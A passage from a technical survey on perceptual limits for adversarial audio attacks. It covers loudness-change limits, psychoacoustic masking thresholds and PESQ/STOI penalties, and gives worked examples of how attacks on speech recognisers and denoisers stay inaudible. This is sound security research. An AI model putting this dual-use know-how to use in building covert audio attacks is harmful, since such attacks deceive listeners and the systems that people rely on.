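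One way to avoid the jumps is to select the active parts of the recording once and use the same selection for both signals. *Q-BWE* (2026), a paper on restoring missing frequencies in speech, does this for evaluation. It keeps the frames whose energy is within 45 dB of the loudest frame in the reference recording, then compares the K-weighted loudness of the two signals over those frames in each frequency band. The selection depends only on the reference, so it stays the same when the other signal changes.

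A fixed selection restores useful gradients but does not make the measure much more sensitive. The background in the example clip is 43 dB below the speech, so it would stay in the selection. Noise with an RMS of 0.032 in the pause would then raise the overall loudness by only 0.2 LU.

### The loudness change and the loudness of the perturbation

A limit in LU can refer to either of two quantities. A *loudness-change limit* κ compares the altered recording with the original:

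$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le \kappa$$

A *relative-loudness limit* m measures the perturbation on its own and requires it to be at least m LU quieter than the recording:

$$L(\delta) - L(x) \le -m$$

Without gating, the relative-loudness limit is an SNR floor of m dB calculated after K-weighting. Abdoli and colleagues used a related but simpler penalty on the perturbation's level, without frequency weighting or comparison with the recording.

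Gating can help a loudness limit catch short bursts. In the earlier example, a 0.1-second burst satisfies a 30 dB SNR floor in an evenly spoken 10-second clip. When the program measures the burst alone, the absolute gate removes the silent blocks around it, and the remaining blocks are about 16 LU quieter than the speech. A relative-loudness limit of 20 LU would therefore reject the burst.

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, use relative loudness as a penalty for hiding a watermark in speech. Their system, AudioSeal, splits the recording and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows. For band b and window w, it computes the loudness difference l_b^w = L(δ_b^w) − L(x_b^w), using a simplified form of the BS.1770 calculation. The penalty is

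$$\sum_{b,w} \mathrm{softmax}(l)_b^w \; l_b^w$$

The softmax weights each difference in proportion to its exponential, so a piece of the watermark that is 5 LU louder relative to the speech than another piece gets about 148 times the weight. The penalty therefore depends almost entirely on the places where the watermark stands out most. San Roman and colleagues chose this form so that the system would not keep lowering the watermark where it was already inaudible.

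AudioSeal's watermark contained far more energy than that of the older system WavMark, with an average SI-SNR of 26.00 dB compared with 38.25 dB. Listeners still gave AudioSeal a mean quality rating of 77.07 out of 100, compared with 71.52 for WavMark and 80.49 for untouched recordings. The margins of error for the two systems overlap, and AudioSeal's training included several other perceptual penalties, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the loudness term. *XAttnMark* (2025), which presents a rival system, describes the loudness comparison as a coarse approach to masking. The comparison covers only the watermark and sound in the same band and window, so it ignores masking across frequencies.

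### How much noise a loudness-change limit admits

Suppose δ is uncorrelated with the speech, so that the products of their matching K-weighted samples average to zero. The energy of the sum is then the sum of the energies. If P_x and P_δ are the K-weighted energies and S is the SNR calculated from them, and if gating has no effect, the loudness change is

$$\Delta L = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x+P_\delta}{P_x} = 10\log_{10}\left(1+10^{-S/10}\right)$$

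| K-weighted SNR | Loudness change |
|---|---|
| 30 dB | 0.004 LU |
| 20 dB | 0.04 LU |
| 10 dB | 0.41 LU |
| 5.9 dB | 1.0 LU |
| 0 dB | 3.0 LU |
| −2.9 dB | 4.7 LU |

A limit of 1 LU allows noise only 5.9 dB below the speech. The UK's Digital Production Partnership recommends that television speech be at least 4 LU louder than background music and effects, which viewers are meant to hear. Even a limit of 0.1 LU allows noise at an SNR of about 16 dB. Enforcing a 20 dB SNR floor for uncorrelated noise would require a limit of about 0.04 LU.

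A 1 LU limit would stop very loud attacks. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), an attack with no limit on its perturbation, aimed at a program that removes noise from speech, reached an SNR of about −2.9 dB, and the paper calls the perturbation clearly audible. If K-weighting left that SNR unchanged, the formula would give a loudness change of 4.7 LU.

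Quieter attacks would pass easily. Xie and colleagues measured an average SNR of 20.03 dB for their perturbations of live speech. Their network produces each perturbation before the speech arrives, so the two are probably only weakly correlated, and the loudness change over the perturbed part would then be about 0.04 LU. If the perturbation is mostly high-pitched and the speech mostly low-pitched, K-weighting could raise the perturbation by up to about 4 dB relative to the speech, but the change would still be only about 0.11 LU.

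Broadcast audio offers a rough check on the formula if the background sound is treated as the perturbation. In *Speech Loudness in Broadcasting and Streaming*, Torcoli, Halimeh and colleagues (2024) measured how much louder the speech was than the background, and how much louder the whole programme was than its speech. In a trailer for the film *Inception*, the speech was 2.9 LU quieter than the background. The formula predicts that the full soundtrack would be 4.7 LU louder than the speech, and the measured difference was 5.6 LU. In a comedy trailer, the speech was 10.8 LU louder than the background, and the predicted difference was 0.3 LU, compared with a measured −0.2 LU. In a mixing tutorial, the speech was 13.9 LU louder than the background, and the predicted difference was 0.2 LU, compared with a measured 0.5 LU.

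The formula should not be expected to match these cases exactly, because Torcoli and colleagues compared speech with background only where someone was speaking, but measured the programme's loudness over the whole soundtrack. The negative difference in the comedy trailer may come from gating, which also produced one in the example clip, or from errors in separating the speech from the background. Adding uncorrelated energy can't produce a negative difference.

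### Why it cannot replace an SNR floor

An optimiser is free to choose a perturbation that is correlated with the speech. Let r be the K-weighted amplitude of δ divided by that of x, and let ρ be their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Without gating, the loudness change becomes

$$\Delta L = 10\log_{10}\left(1+r^2+2\rho r\right)$$

The loudness change is zero whenever ρ = −r/2, so for any r up to 2 some perturbations leave the loudness unchanged. An optimiser can produce one by adding noise and turning the whole file down. If the noise has as much energy as the speech, the mixture is 3 LU louder than the original. Turning it down by 3 dB restores the original loudness, but the noise is still as loud as the speech, and the SNR relative to the original recording is only 2.3 dB.

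A K-weighted SNR floor of 20 dB keeps the change in ungated loudness within 1 LU. At or above that floor, r is at most 0.1, so the loudness can rise by at most 0.83 LU or fall by at most 0.92 LU, whatever the correlation. Limiting the loudness change to 1 LU does not guarantee a useful minimum SNR.

SNR is more misleading than loudness change when only the volume changes. Turning a recording up by 1 dB multiplies every sample by 1.122, so δ = 0.122x and the SNR is 18.3 dB. This breaks a 20 dB floor even though the change added no noise. The loudness change is 1 LU, which correctly reflects the increase in volume. Uncorrelated noise at the same K-weighted SNR would change the loudness by only 0.06 LU, so loudness change barely reflects added noise.

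In the ITU's listening tests, participants adjusted the level of each recording until it sounded as loud as a reference. Across 336 recordings, their settings had a correlation of 0.977 with the algorithm's predictions, which is strong evidence that the algorithm measures the loudness of ordinary broadcast material. Participants were not asked to tell recordings apart, so the tests do not show that two recordings with the same loudness are indistinguishable. According to the standard, the algorithm is also generally unsuitable for pure tones, so its measurement of a whistle-like perturbation may be unreliable.

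### Level jumps and loudness normalisation

A loudness-change limit helps catch accidental changes in volume. A voice-protection program might rescale its output to avoid clipping, or save it at a standard loudness. If the original is at −20 LUFS and the protected version is at −14 LUFS, the loudness check would show a 6 LU increase. The SNR would be about 0 dB, but it would not show that a volume change was the cause.

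Normalisation after publication can make the speech quieter in the adversarial file than in the original. It applies one gain to the whole file, so the SNR stays the same, but the perturbation contributes to the measured loudness that determines the gain. If the perturbation raises the loudness by 3 LU, a platform that normalises every file to the same target will play the speech 3 dB quieter than in the original. A limit on loudness change keeps this difference small. The comparison has to use the files before normalisation, because afterwards both have the target loudness and any perturbation would pass.

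A single figure for the whole recording can also hide a brief jump in volume. Torcoli and colleagues describe two standard measures for shorter periods, short-term loudness over a moving 3-second window and momentary loudness over 400 ms. Suppose a 0.1-second burst with an RMS of 0.032 falls in a pause whose background has an RMS of 0.001. The relative gate may exclude the pause from the overall loudness, but the momentary loudness rises by 24 LU. If the same burst falls during speech with an RMS of 0.1, the momentary loudness rises by only about 0.1 LU. A limit on every 400 ms window would therefore restrict bursts in quiet passages but still allow considerable noise during speech.

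## Penalties built on auditory masking

Neither SNR nor LUFS reflects auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one. A masking threshold accounts for this by estimating how strong an added sound can be, in each short frame of the recording and each narrow range of frequencies, before people hear it.

In *simultaneous masking*, a loud sound, called the masker, hides quieter sounds that occur at the same time and at nearby frequencies. It hides sounds above its own frequency better than those below. In *temporal masking*, the hidden sound comes just before or just after the masker. Masking after the masker (post-masking) fades over roughly 100 ms, while masking before it (pre-masking) covers 20 ms at most. MP3 encoders use models of masking to find the parts of a recording that they can store less accurately. An optimiser can use the same models to find where it can hide a perturbation.

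### Computing a threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives all the formulas for a simple model that covers only simultaneous masking. The program computes the short-time spectrum in overlapping frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 ms at 16,000 samples per second, with frequency bins 7.8 Hz apart. It converts the powers to decibels and, because the playback level is unknown, shifts them so that each frame's strongest bin is at 96 dB.

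Even in a silent room, people can't hear sounds below a certain level, called the threshold in quiet. With the frequency f in kilohertz, the program approximates it as

$$T_q(f) = 3.64 f^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2} + 0.001 f^4$$

This gives 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive.

The program then looks for maskers, which are bins that are local peaks, lie above the threshold in quiet, and are the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 critical bands, within which the ear largely pools energy. One Bark is about 157 Hz wide near 1,000 Hz and wider at higher frequencies. More complete models also separate tonal maskers, such as the harmonics of a vowel, from noise maskers, such as the hiss of an "s". Qin and colleagues treat every masker as tonal. Because noise hides other sounds better than a tone of the same level,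 this keeps the threshold conservatively low.

Each masker raises the threshold around it. If its level is P and its position on the Bark scale is b_m, its contribution at position b is

$$T(b) = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_m + S(b-b_m)$$

where the spreading function S describes how masking falls off with distance:

$$S(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 27\,\Delta & \Delta \le 0 \\ \left(-27 + 0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\right)\Delta & \Delta > 0 \end{cases}$$

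An 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz is at 8.51 on the Bark scale. At that frequency, the masking threshold is 8.4 dB below the masker, or 71.6 dB. Towards higher frequencies, the threshold falls by 12.2 dB per Bark for a masker this loud, so it is 57.1 dB at the 1,200 Hz bin, which is 1.19 Bark higher. Towards lower frequencies, it falls more steeply, by 27 dB per Bark, so it is 34.7 dB at the 800 Hz bin, which is 1.37 Bark lower.

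To get the final threshold θ for a bin, the program adds the powers of all the contributions and the threshold in quiet:

$$\theta = 10\log_{10}\left(10^{T_q/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\right)$$

At 1,200 Hz the threshold in quiet is 2.7 dB. A second masker of 70 dB at 1,500 Hz would contribute 20.5 dB. Adding both to the 57.1 dB raises it by about 0.001 dB, because the strongest contribution makes up nearly all of the sum. Two equal contributions would give a threshold 3 dB higher than either alone.

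A perturbation component of 55 dB at 1,200 Hz is therefore 2.1 dB below the threshold, and one of 65 dB is 7.9 dB above it. If the speech has only 50 dB in that bin, because the bin lies between two harmonics, a perturbation there can be 7 dB stronger than the speech and still be below the threshold. Any reasonable SNR floor applied bin by bin would forbid this.

### Scaling the gradient by the headroom

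The attacks from 2018 and 2019 used these thresholds in three ways. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, changed the gradient but not the attack loss. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another.

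For frame t and bin k, let H be the threshold and D the perturbation's level. The headroom is

$$\Phi(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \mu$$

where μ is the masking tolerance, the number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed the threshold. (The paper writes it λ, although it is not a trade-off weight.) The program sets negative headroom to zero, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient in each bin by the result. A second factor, which depends only on H, favours the bins with high thresholds throughout.

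This method slows the perturbation's growth in a bin and stops it at the limit, but it doesn't reduce a perturbation that is already over the limit. A change in one bin also leaks into its neighbours, so the perturbation can drift over the threshold. The table gives results for about 70 speech recordings after 500 steps. The word error rate here compares the transcript with the attack's target phrase, so a low rate means a successful attack.

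| Masking tolerance | Error rate against the target phrase | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Lowering the tolerance from 40 dB to 20 dB more than tripled the error rate but reduced the average excess by only about 1 dB. At zero tolerance, the excess was still 3.05 dB. Most attacks at zero tolerance succeeded when allowed up to 5,000 steps, but Schönherr and colleagues advise against running that many because every step adds some noise. Among successful examples, the average SNR was 19.38 dB at zero tolerance and 21.76 dB at a tolerance of 20 dB, so the strictest setting did not produce the smallest perturbations.

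They ran two listening tests. In the first, 22 listeners transcribed the original recordings with an error rate of 12.59% and the adversarial ones with an error rate of 12.61%, and nobody made out the hidden phrases. In the second, 27 listeners compared each version with the original and rated its sound quality from 0 to 100. They rated the versions made with thresholds clearly higher than those made without them, but usually lower than the original. The ratings came close to the original's for only one of the nine recordings, which was of birdsong. The adversarial speech was thus about as intelligible as the original, but listeners could generally hear the difference when they compared the two.

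### Penalising only the excess

Qin and colleagues turned the threshold into a perceptual penalty. For each frame, they average the perturbation's excess over the threshold across all the bins:

$$P(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(D(k) - \theta(k),\; 0\right)$$

With frames of 2,048 samples, K is 1,025. The penalty is called a hinge penalty because it is flat up to a point and then rises. In the example bin, a 65 dB component adds 7.9 to the sum and a 55 dB one adds nothing.

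The hinge penalty is flat below the masking threshold, so making an inaudible component quieter does not reduce the penalty, and the optimiser can use the full range below the threshold for the attack. The finished perturbation therefore tends to lie close to the threshold in many bins, which leaves no margin for error if the masking model sets the threshold too high.

The penalty did not work well when applied from the start, because it was hard to bring large perturbations under the threshold while also fooling the recogniser. Qin and colleagues therefore first ran an ordinary attack with a shrinking peak limit, then removed the limit and added the penalty. In this second stage, the program raised or lowered the trade-off weight depending on whether the attack was still succeeding (discussed in a later section).

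They also found the logarithms unstable in the gradient calculation, so they replaced the decibel values of D and θ with the corresponding powers. This leaves the threshold where it was but changes the penalty for exceeding it. Where the threshold is 60 dB, an excess of 10 dB adds a penalty of 10⁷ − 10⁶, or nine million. Where the threshold is 20 dB, the same excess adds only 900. Removing an excess from the faint parts of the spectrum therefore reduces the penalty far less, even though people may hear it just as well there.

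All 1,000 attacks on Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google, produced the exact target sentence. For the listening study, Qin and colleagues took 100 of these examples and made a matching set with Carlini and Wagner's method. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple check questions, and asked each participant to judge 20 clips or pairs through headphones. Participants could replay the audio as often as they liked. Each of them answered one of three questions:

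| Question | Result with the masking penalty | Carlini–Wagner examples | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this single clip contain any background noise? | 23% said yes | 66% said yes | 19% for clean clips |
| Which of two clips is the more natural? | 66% chose the clean clip | 82% chose the clean clip | 50% if guessing |
| Are these two clips identical? | 76% said yes | 24% said yes | 85% for truly identical clips |

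The 23% did not differ significantly from the rate for clean clips, so someone who heard only the adversarial recording had little reason to suspect it. But when participants could compare it with the original, some heard the difference. If they picked the clean clip whenever they heard a difference and guessed otherwise, the 66% implies that they heard a difference in about a third of the comparisons. They also did about 3% better in the second half of the session, which suggests that practice helps. The penalty was a large improvement on a peak limit, but "imperceptible" in the paper's title fits the single-clip result better than the paired results.

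### Weighting energy by its audibility

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, charge for all of the perturbation's energy but make it cheaper where the threshold is high. In frame n, the energy at frequency f has the weight

$$w_n(f) = 10^{-\beta\,\theta_n(f)}, \qquad \beta = 0.06$$

In the worked example, the threshold is 57.1 dB at 1,200 Hz and 34.7 dB at 800 Hz, so the penalty for the same energy is about 22 times as large at 800 Hz. If β were 0.1, the penalty would measure energy exactly relative to the threshold, and the factor would be 174. The smaller β used in the example compresses the differences between frequencies.

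Unlike the hinge, this penalty is a smooth quadratic function of the perturbation. Because the frequency transform is linear, the penalty for a frame can be written as δₙᵀGₙδₙ, where δₙ is the list of samples in that frame and Gₙ is a fixed matrix. The program computes these matrices once from the original recording. After that it works directly on the samples, with no frequency transform at each step and none of the logarithms that had caused instability. The full problem also has a limit on the perturbation's length:

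$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \alpha L(x+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,P(\delta)$$

Here the constant α multiplies the attack loss, so α = 1 switches the penalty off and lower values strengthen it.

Szurley and Kolter attacked 100 recordings with α = 1 and again with α = 0.8, and DeepSpeech transcribed the target phrase every time. With the penalty, the average SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had about 2.4 times as much energy. Yet the average PESQ score, which predicts perceived quality, rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5.

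The two results are compatible because SNR accounts only for how much energy the perturbation has, while audibility also depends on the frequencies where that energy lies. With the earlier thresholds of 57.1 dB at 1,200 Hz and 34.7 dB at 800 Hz, a perturbation with 45 dB in each bin has a total level of 48 dB and exceeds the 800 Hz threshold by 10 dB. A perturbation with 55 dB at 1,200 Hz and 30 dB at 800 Hz has a total level of 55 dB, which makes the SNR 7 dB worse, but it lies below both thresholds. Without the penalty, nothing in the optimisation favoured the second arrangement.

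Szurley and Kolter give much the same explanation, but they used PESQ to avoid running a listening test. PESQ contains its own model of hearing, so a perturbation shaped by a related model would probably score well whether or not listeners agreed with the score. The score approached its maximum at α = 0.4, and some attacks began to fail at α = 0.3.

### Stricter thresholds in attacks on speech denoisers

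Ettenhofer and colleagues later used a more detailed approximation of masking than Qin and colleagues had. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to the masking model and tested the result with listeners. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) published the study under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

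The attack targeted four open-source neural networks that remove background noise from speech. It aimed to make their output unintelligible while the noisy input still sounded the same to a listener. It minimised the output's STOI score as its loss, and did not use STOI to limit the perturbation.

They changed the thresholds in three respects:

- They converted sample values to playback levels on a fixed scale, instead of setting the strongest bin to 96 dB.
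- They added temporal masking. The threshold that a sound produces decays exponentially over the following frames, falling to 37% after 50 ms, and they cut it off at 100 ms. Going backwards in time it decays eight times as fast, with a cut-off at 20 ms. Where several thresholds apply to the same bin, the program takes the highest.
- They lowered every threshold by 12 dB, because listeners had been able to detect the perturbations of both Schönherr's and Qin's groups.

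They also treated the threshold as a hard limit and enforced it by projection. After each step, the program shrinks any bin that exceeds its threshold and leaves the others alone:

$$\tilde\delta(t,k) \leftarrow \tilde\delta(t,k)\cdot\min\left(1,\;10^{(\theta(t,k)-D(t,k))/20}\right)$$

Here δ̃ is the perturbation's short-time spectrum. Lowering the example threshold of 57.1 dB by 12 dB gives 45.1 dB, so a component of 65 dB would shrink to about a tenth of its amplitude. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried adjusting a penalty weight, as Qin and colleagues had, and found that projection worked better. They say that projection always finds a permitted perturbation, though not necessarily the nearest one. The guarantee may be slightly too strong, because the frames overlap. When the program recombines the separately clipped frames into one waveform, some of its bins can end up a little above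 their thresholds.

The attacks worked even on nearly clean speech without echo. Without an attack, the denoisers raised the STOI score by about 0.04 on average. Under attack, the output of three models scored between 0.99 and 1.25 lower than the input, and the output of the fourth, FullSubNet+, scored 0.49 lower. FullSubNet+'s gradients often grew so large that the calculation broke down. This hampered the attack but did not make the model inherently robust.

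Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory took part in the human tests, which did not include FullSubNet+. Each participant transcribed 18 five-second clips: six attacked recordings before denoising, six denoised versions of unattacked recordings, and six denoised versions of attacked recordings. Participants understood the first two kinds reasonably well and almost nothing of the third. With 95% confidence, average word accuracy was at least 46 percentage points lower for the third kind than for either of the others.

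The same people then took an ABX test with 12 pairs of clips. For each pair, they heard the clean clip, the attacked clip and a third clip that repeated one of them, and said which one it repeated. They were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower 95% confidence bound was 47.8%, so the result was not significantly above chance.

That supports the claim that the perturbation was hard to hear, but it does not establish that nobody heard it, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. An accuracy of 59% would have been significantly above chance if all 180 judgements had been independent. They were not, since everyone judged the same 12 pairs, so Schwarzer and colleagues chose a cautious method. They note that a less cautious one might have led to the opposite conclusion. Accuracy also varied considerably between participants and between clips.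 The test used stricter thresholds than the main experiments (16 dB below the standard model, with faster-fading post-masking), so it does not show how audible the perturbations were at 12 dB.

They then compared reductions of 8, 12 and 16 dB, again with faster-fading post-masking at the strictest setting. In the samples they listened to themselves, 8 dB left an audible crackle, which disappeared as they tightened the limit. Tightening the limit weakened the attack most when the speech had little background noise or echo, since such recordings contain less sound to mask a perturbation. Averaged over all conditions, the attack still severely damaged the output at the strictest setting.

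Most of the automatic quality scores did not differ significantly between the attacked inputs at the three settings. Schwarzer and colleagues take this to mean that even the loosest setting changed the audio very little. The crackle suggests that the scores may instead be too insensitive to detect changes that an attentive listener hears.

A further experiment, on one recording and one denoiser, separated the effects of the changes. Without temporal masking, the thresholds had to be 3.6 dB higher for the attack to do the same damage. Qin and colleagues' original thresholds, with no reduction, gave the strongest attack and the most audible artefacts of the five versions compared.

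### When a masking penalty has little effect

A perturbation can be loud even when the objective includes a masking penalty. *DUAP*, the 2026 attack on both speech and speaker recognition, combines a hinge penalty with a peak limit and describes the result as imperceptible. Its perturbation has an average SNR of −6.96 dB, so the noise has about five times the energy of the speech. NISQA, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings, gave the altered recordings an average of 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study included no listeners, but noise at that level would be obvious.

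The paper's own comparison shows how little the penalty contributed:

| | With the masking penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition disrupted | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Speaker recognition fooled | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SNR | −6.96 dB | −7.04 dB |
| Predicted quality rating | 1.632 | 1.625 |

Increasing the penalty's weight improved the predicted quality but made the attack much less successful against speech recognition. The chosen weight is evidently so small that the perturbation could exceed the masking thresholds by a large margin, leaving the peak limit as the main constraint.

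The attack also faces a harder problem than the others in this section, because it uses one universal perturbation for every recording. Masking thresholds differ between recordings, so a perturbation masked by a vowel in one recording may fall in a pause in another. Schwarzer and colleagues built universal perturbations that stayed strictly within the thresholds by taking the lowest threshold in each bin across all the recordings. These perturbations only slightly degraded the denoisers' output, while the universal attack that did great damage far exceeded the thresholds.

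### Where the thresholds can be wrong

The formulas summarise experiments on many listeners, so they describe average hearing. Someone with better hearing, or more practice at listening for faults, may detect a sound below the calculated threshold. The spread of results among the 15 experts and the improvement during Qin and colleagues' sessions are consistent with this.

The threshold also depends on an assumed playback level. In the worked example, the permitted component at 1,200 Hz is 22.9 dB below the masker. If the listener turns the volume down by 30 dB, the masker's level at the ear drops from 80 dB to 50 dB, and its masking spreads less to higher frequencies. According to the same formulas, a component must then be about 36 dB below the masker to stay hidden. The perturbation is still only 22.9 dB below, so it exceeds the threshold by about 13 dB and becomes audible.

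Turning the volume up can make the perturbation audible in quiet passages, where the threshold in quiet may be all that hides it. Szurley and Kolter found that their penalty moved much of the perturbation into high frequencies during pauses in the speech, and attributed this to the threshold in quiet. If the listener raises the volume by 10 dB, that part of the perturbation becomes 10 dB stronger at the ear, but the threshold in quiet is unchanged.

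Scaling each frame separately also makes the masking threshold too high in quiet passages. Qin and colleagues' formula puts the strongest bin of every frame at 96 dB, whether the frame contains a pause or a shout. If the background in a pause is 43 dB quieter than the speech, the modelled threshold falls by only 6.3 dB per Bark toward higher frequencies, when it should fall by about 22 dB. One Bark above the masker, the threshold is therefore 16 dB too high. Schönherr and colleagues avoided this by scaling the whole recording once.

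Another error can arise because the program checks each bin separately, while the ear pools energy across a critical band. Near 1,000 Hz, about 20 of Qin and colleagues' bins fit into one Bark. If the perturbation just reaches the threshold in all of them, its total energy in that band is 13 dB above the threshold for a single bin. This may partly explain why listeners heard perturbations that met the computed limit, and why lowering the thresholds by 12 to 16 dB helped.

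Frame edges also cause a problem that audio engineers call pre-echo. Suppose a loud word begins 30 ms before the end of a 128 ms frame. The word raises the threshold for the entire frame, including the 98 ms before it starts, although pre-masking covers only about the last 20 ms of that silence. Overlapping frames help somewhat, because an earlier frame contains the silence without the word. But programs fade each frame in and out before analysing it, and the standard fade multiplies a sample 8 ms from the end of such a frame by only 0.04. Noise just before the word therefore barely counts in that earlier frame. Schwarzer and colleagues' frames last only 32 ms, which shortens the stretch where noise could be audible, but their frequency bins are four times as wide.

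## Penalties built on PESQ and STOI

A masking threshold marks where a perturbation should become audible, but it doesn't predict how bad the result will sound beyond that point. PESQ, the speech-quality score, and STOI, the intelligibility score, each compare an altered recording with its original and grade the whole of it with a single number. Either score can serve as a perceptual penalty if the optimiser charges for the shortfall from a perfect result:

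$$P_{\text{PESQ}} = 4.5 - \mathrm{PESQ}(x,\,x+\delta), \qquad P_{\text{STOI}} = 1 - \mathrm{STOI}(x,\,x+\delta)$$

PESQ contains steps that give no usable gradient, so an optimiser needs a differentiable proxy. STOI needs almost no changes, but audio with loud noise can still get a perfect STOI score.

### How PESQ arrives at a rating

ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), which engineers call P.862, defined the score for telephone networks and for codecs, the programs that compress calls. Kim, El-Khamy and Lee (2019), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for the Joint Optimization of Perceptual Speech Metric*, give formulas for most of the steps:

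1. *Level alignment.* The program scales both recordings to the same average power between 300 and 3,000 Hz.
2. *Time alignment.* It estimates the delay between them, which can change during a call.
3. *Bark spectrum.* It computes the energy of each frame in 49 bands spaced along the Bark scale.
4. *Equalisation.* It compensates for steady differences in frequency balance and for changes in gain.
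5. *Loudness.* It converts the energy E in each band to loudness, where P₀ is the hearing threshold, S is a scaling constant and γ is about 0.23:

$$\ell = S\left(\frac{P_0}{0.5}\right)^{\gamma}\left[\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{E}{P_0}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right]$$

6. *Disturbance.* It subtracts one loudness from the other in each band and frame. A difference smaller than a quarter of the lower loudness counts as zero, and the program reduces any larger difference by that amount.

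The program then totals the disturbance in two ways. The symmetric total treats added and missing sound alike. The asymmetric total emphasises added sound, because it multiplies each disturbance by

$$h = \left(\frac{B_{\text{altered}}+50}{B_{\text{original}}+50}\right)^{1.2}$$

where B is the energy in the band. The program sets h to zero if it is below 3 and to 12 if it is above 12. Finally, it averages both totals over time and computes

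$$\mathrm{PESQ} = 4.5 - 0.1\,d_{\text{sym}} - 0.0309\,d_{\text{asym}}$$

PESQ's averaging gives short bursts of distortion a large influence on the score. Within each group of 20 frames, about a third of a second, PESQ raises the disturbances to the sixth power, averages them and takes the sixth root. If one frame has a disturbance of 10 and the other 19 have none, the result is 6.1, where an ordinary average would be 0.5. Segmental SNR, by contrast, may not reflect a burst at all.

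The original PESQ formula gives an untouched recording a score of 4.5. A later wideband version converts the result to a scale with a maximum of 4.64, so PESQ scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same scale.

### Where the gradient fails, and what the score forgives

| Step in PESQ | Difficulty for an optimiser |
|---|---|
| Time alignment, and a second alignment of badly matched stretches | The program searches for the best delay, and its choice can jump |
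| Recursive filter | The gradient has to run back through a very long chain of earlier samples |
| Silence thresholds in the equalisation | Quiet parts drop in and out of the calculation |
| Cut-off for small disturbances | The gradient is zero below the cut-off |
| Asymmetry factor h | It jumps from 0 to 3 and is constant above 12 |

The alignment steps matter little here because x and x + δ have the same length and start together, but the cut-off for small disturbances matters more. Well above the hearing threshold, loudness grows roughly as the 0.23 power of energy, so a band's energy must rise to about 2.5 times its original value before its loudness rises by a quarter. The asymmetry factor reaches 3 at almost the same point. Noise with up to 1.5 times the energy of the speech in the same band and frame therefore adds nothing to either total.

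PESQ does not penalise noise nearly 2 dB above the speech in the same band, whereas in the masking formulas of Qin and colleagues, the threshold at the frequency of a 1,000 Hz masker is 8.4 dB below the masker. PESQ was meant to grade calls whose faults people could already hear, so its designers had little need to find the point where a fault becomes audible. A PESQ penalty mainly restrains noise in the pauses and in the bands where the speech is weak.

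The ITU withdrew PESQ (P.862) and its companion standards on 5 January 2024 and refers readers to POLQA (P.863), which dates from 2011. POLQA takes a similar approach, with improvements for modern telephone systems and support for the full range of audible frequencies. Researchers still use PESQ widely because it takes little computation and free implementations are easy to find. However, Schwarzer and colleagues could not use PESQ in their attack on denoisers because its owners refused them an academic licence. POLQA needs at least about three seconds of speech, which rules out many short test recordings.

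Even the exact version of PESQ is defined by a particular program, the C code that ITU (2001) published with the standard. This code takes precedence over the written description, and a conformance test checks whether other implementations match it.

### How STOI compares two recordings

In *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*, Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011) designed STOI to predict how many words people would understand in speech processed by a noise-reduction program. They treated intelligibility as separate from quality, by which they meant how pleasant and natural speech sounds.

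STOI resamples both recordings to 10,000 samples per second and cuts them into overlapping frames of 256 samples. It removes every frame in which the original is more than 40 dB quieter than in its loudest frame, because silence contributes nothing to intelligibility. It then computes the amplitude in 15 third-octave bands from 150 Hz to about 4,300 Hz.

The comparison uses segments of 30 frames, or 384 ms. Let a be the list of 30 amplitudes in one band of the original, and y the matching list for the altered recording. The program scales y to the same overall size as a, and clips any value that is far too large:

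$$y'(n) = \min\left(\frac{\|a\|}{\|y\|}\,y(n),\;\left(1+10^{0.75}\right)a(n)\right)$$

The constant is about 6.62. The intelligibility of the segment is the correlation between the two lists,

$$d = \frac{(a-\bar a)\cdot(y'-\bar y')}{\|a-\bar a\|\;\|y'-\bar y'\|}$$

where a bar denotes an average, and the STOI score is the average of d over all bands and segments.

*On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (Kolbæk, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the exponent as −0.75, which would make the constant 1.18. This appears to be a sign error, since the original limit of −15 dB corresponds to +0.75.

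In three experiments, Taal and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between STOI and the share of words listeners understood, after fitting a non-linear curve. STOI predicts intelligibility much less accurately when the noise fluctuates strongly, as a competing voice does. Kolbæk and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.47 for such noise, compared with more than 0.90 for the extended version, ESTOI. ESTOI normalises each band over time and then each frame across the bands, so it also compares the shape of the spectrum at each moment.

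### A high score with plainly audible noise

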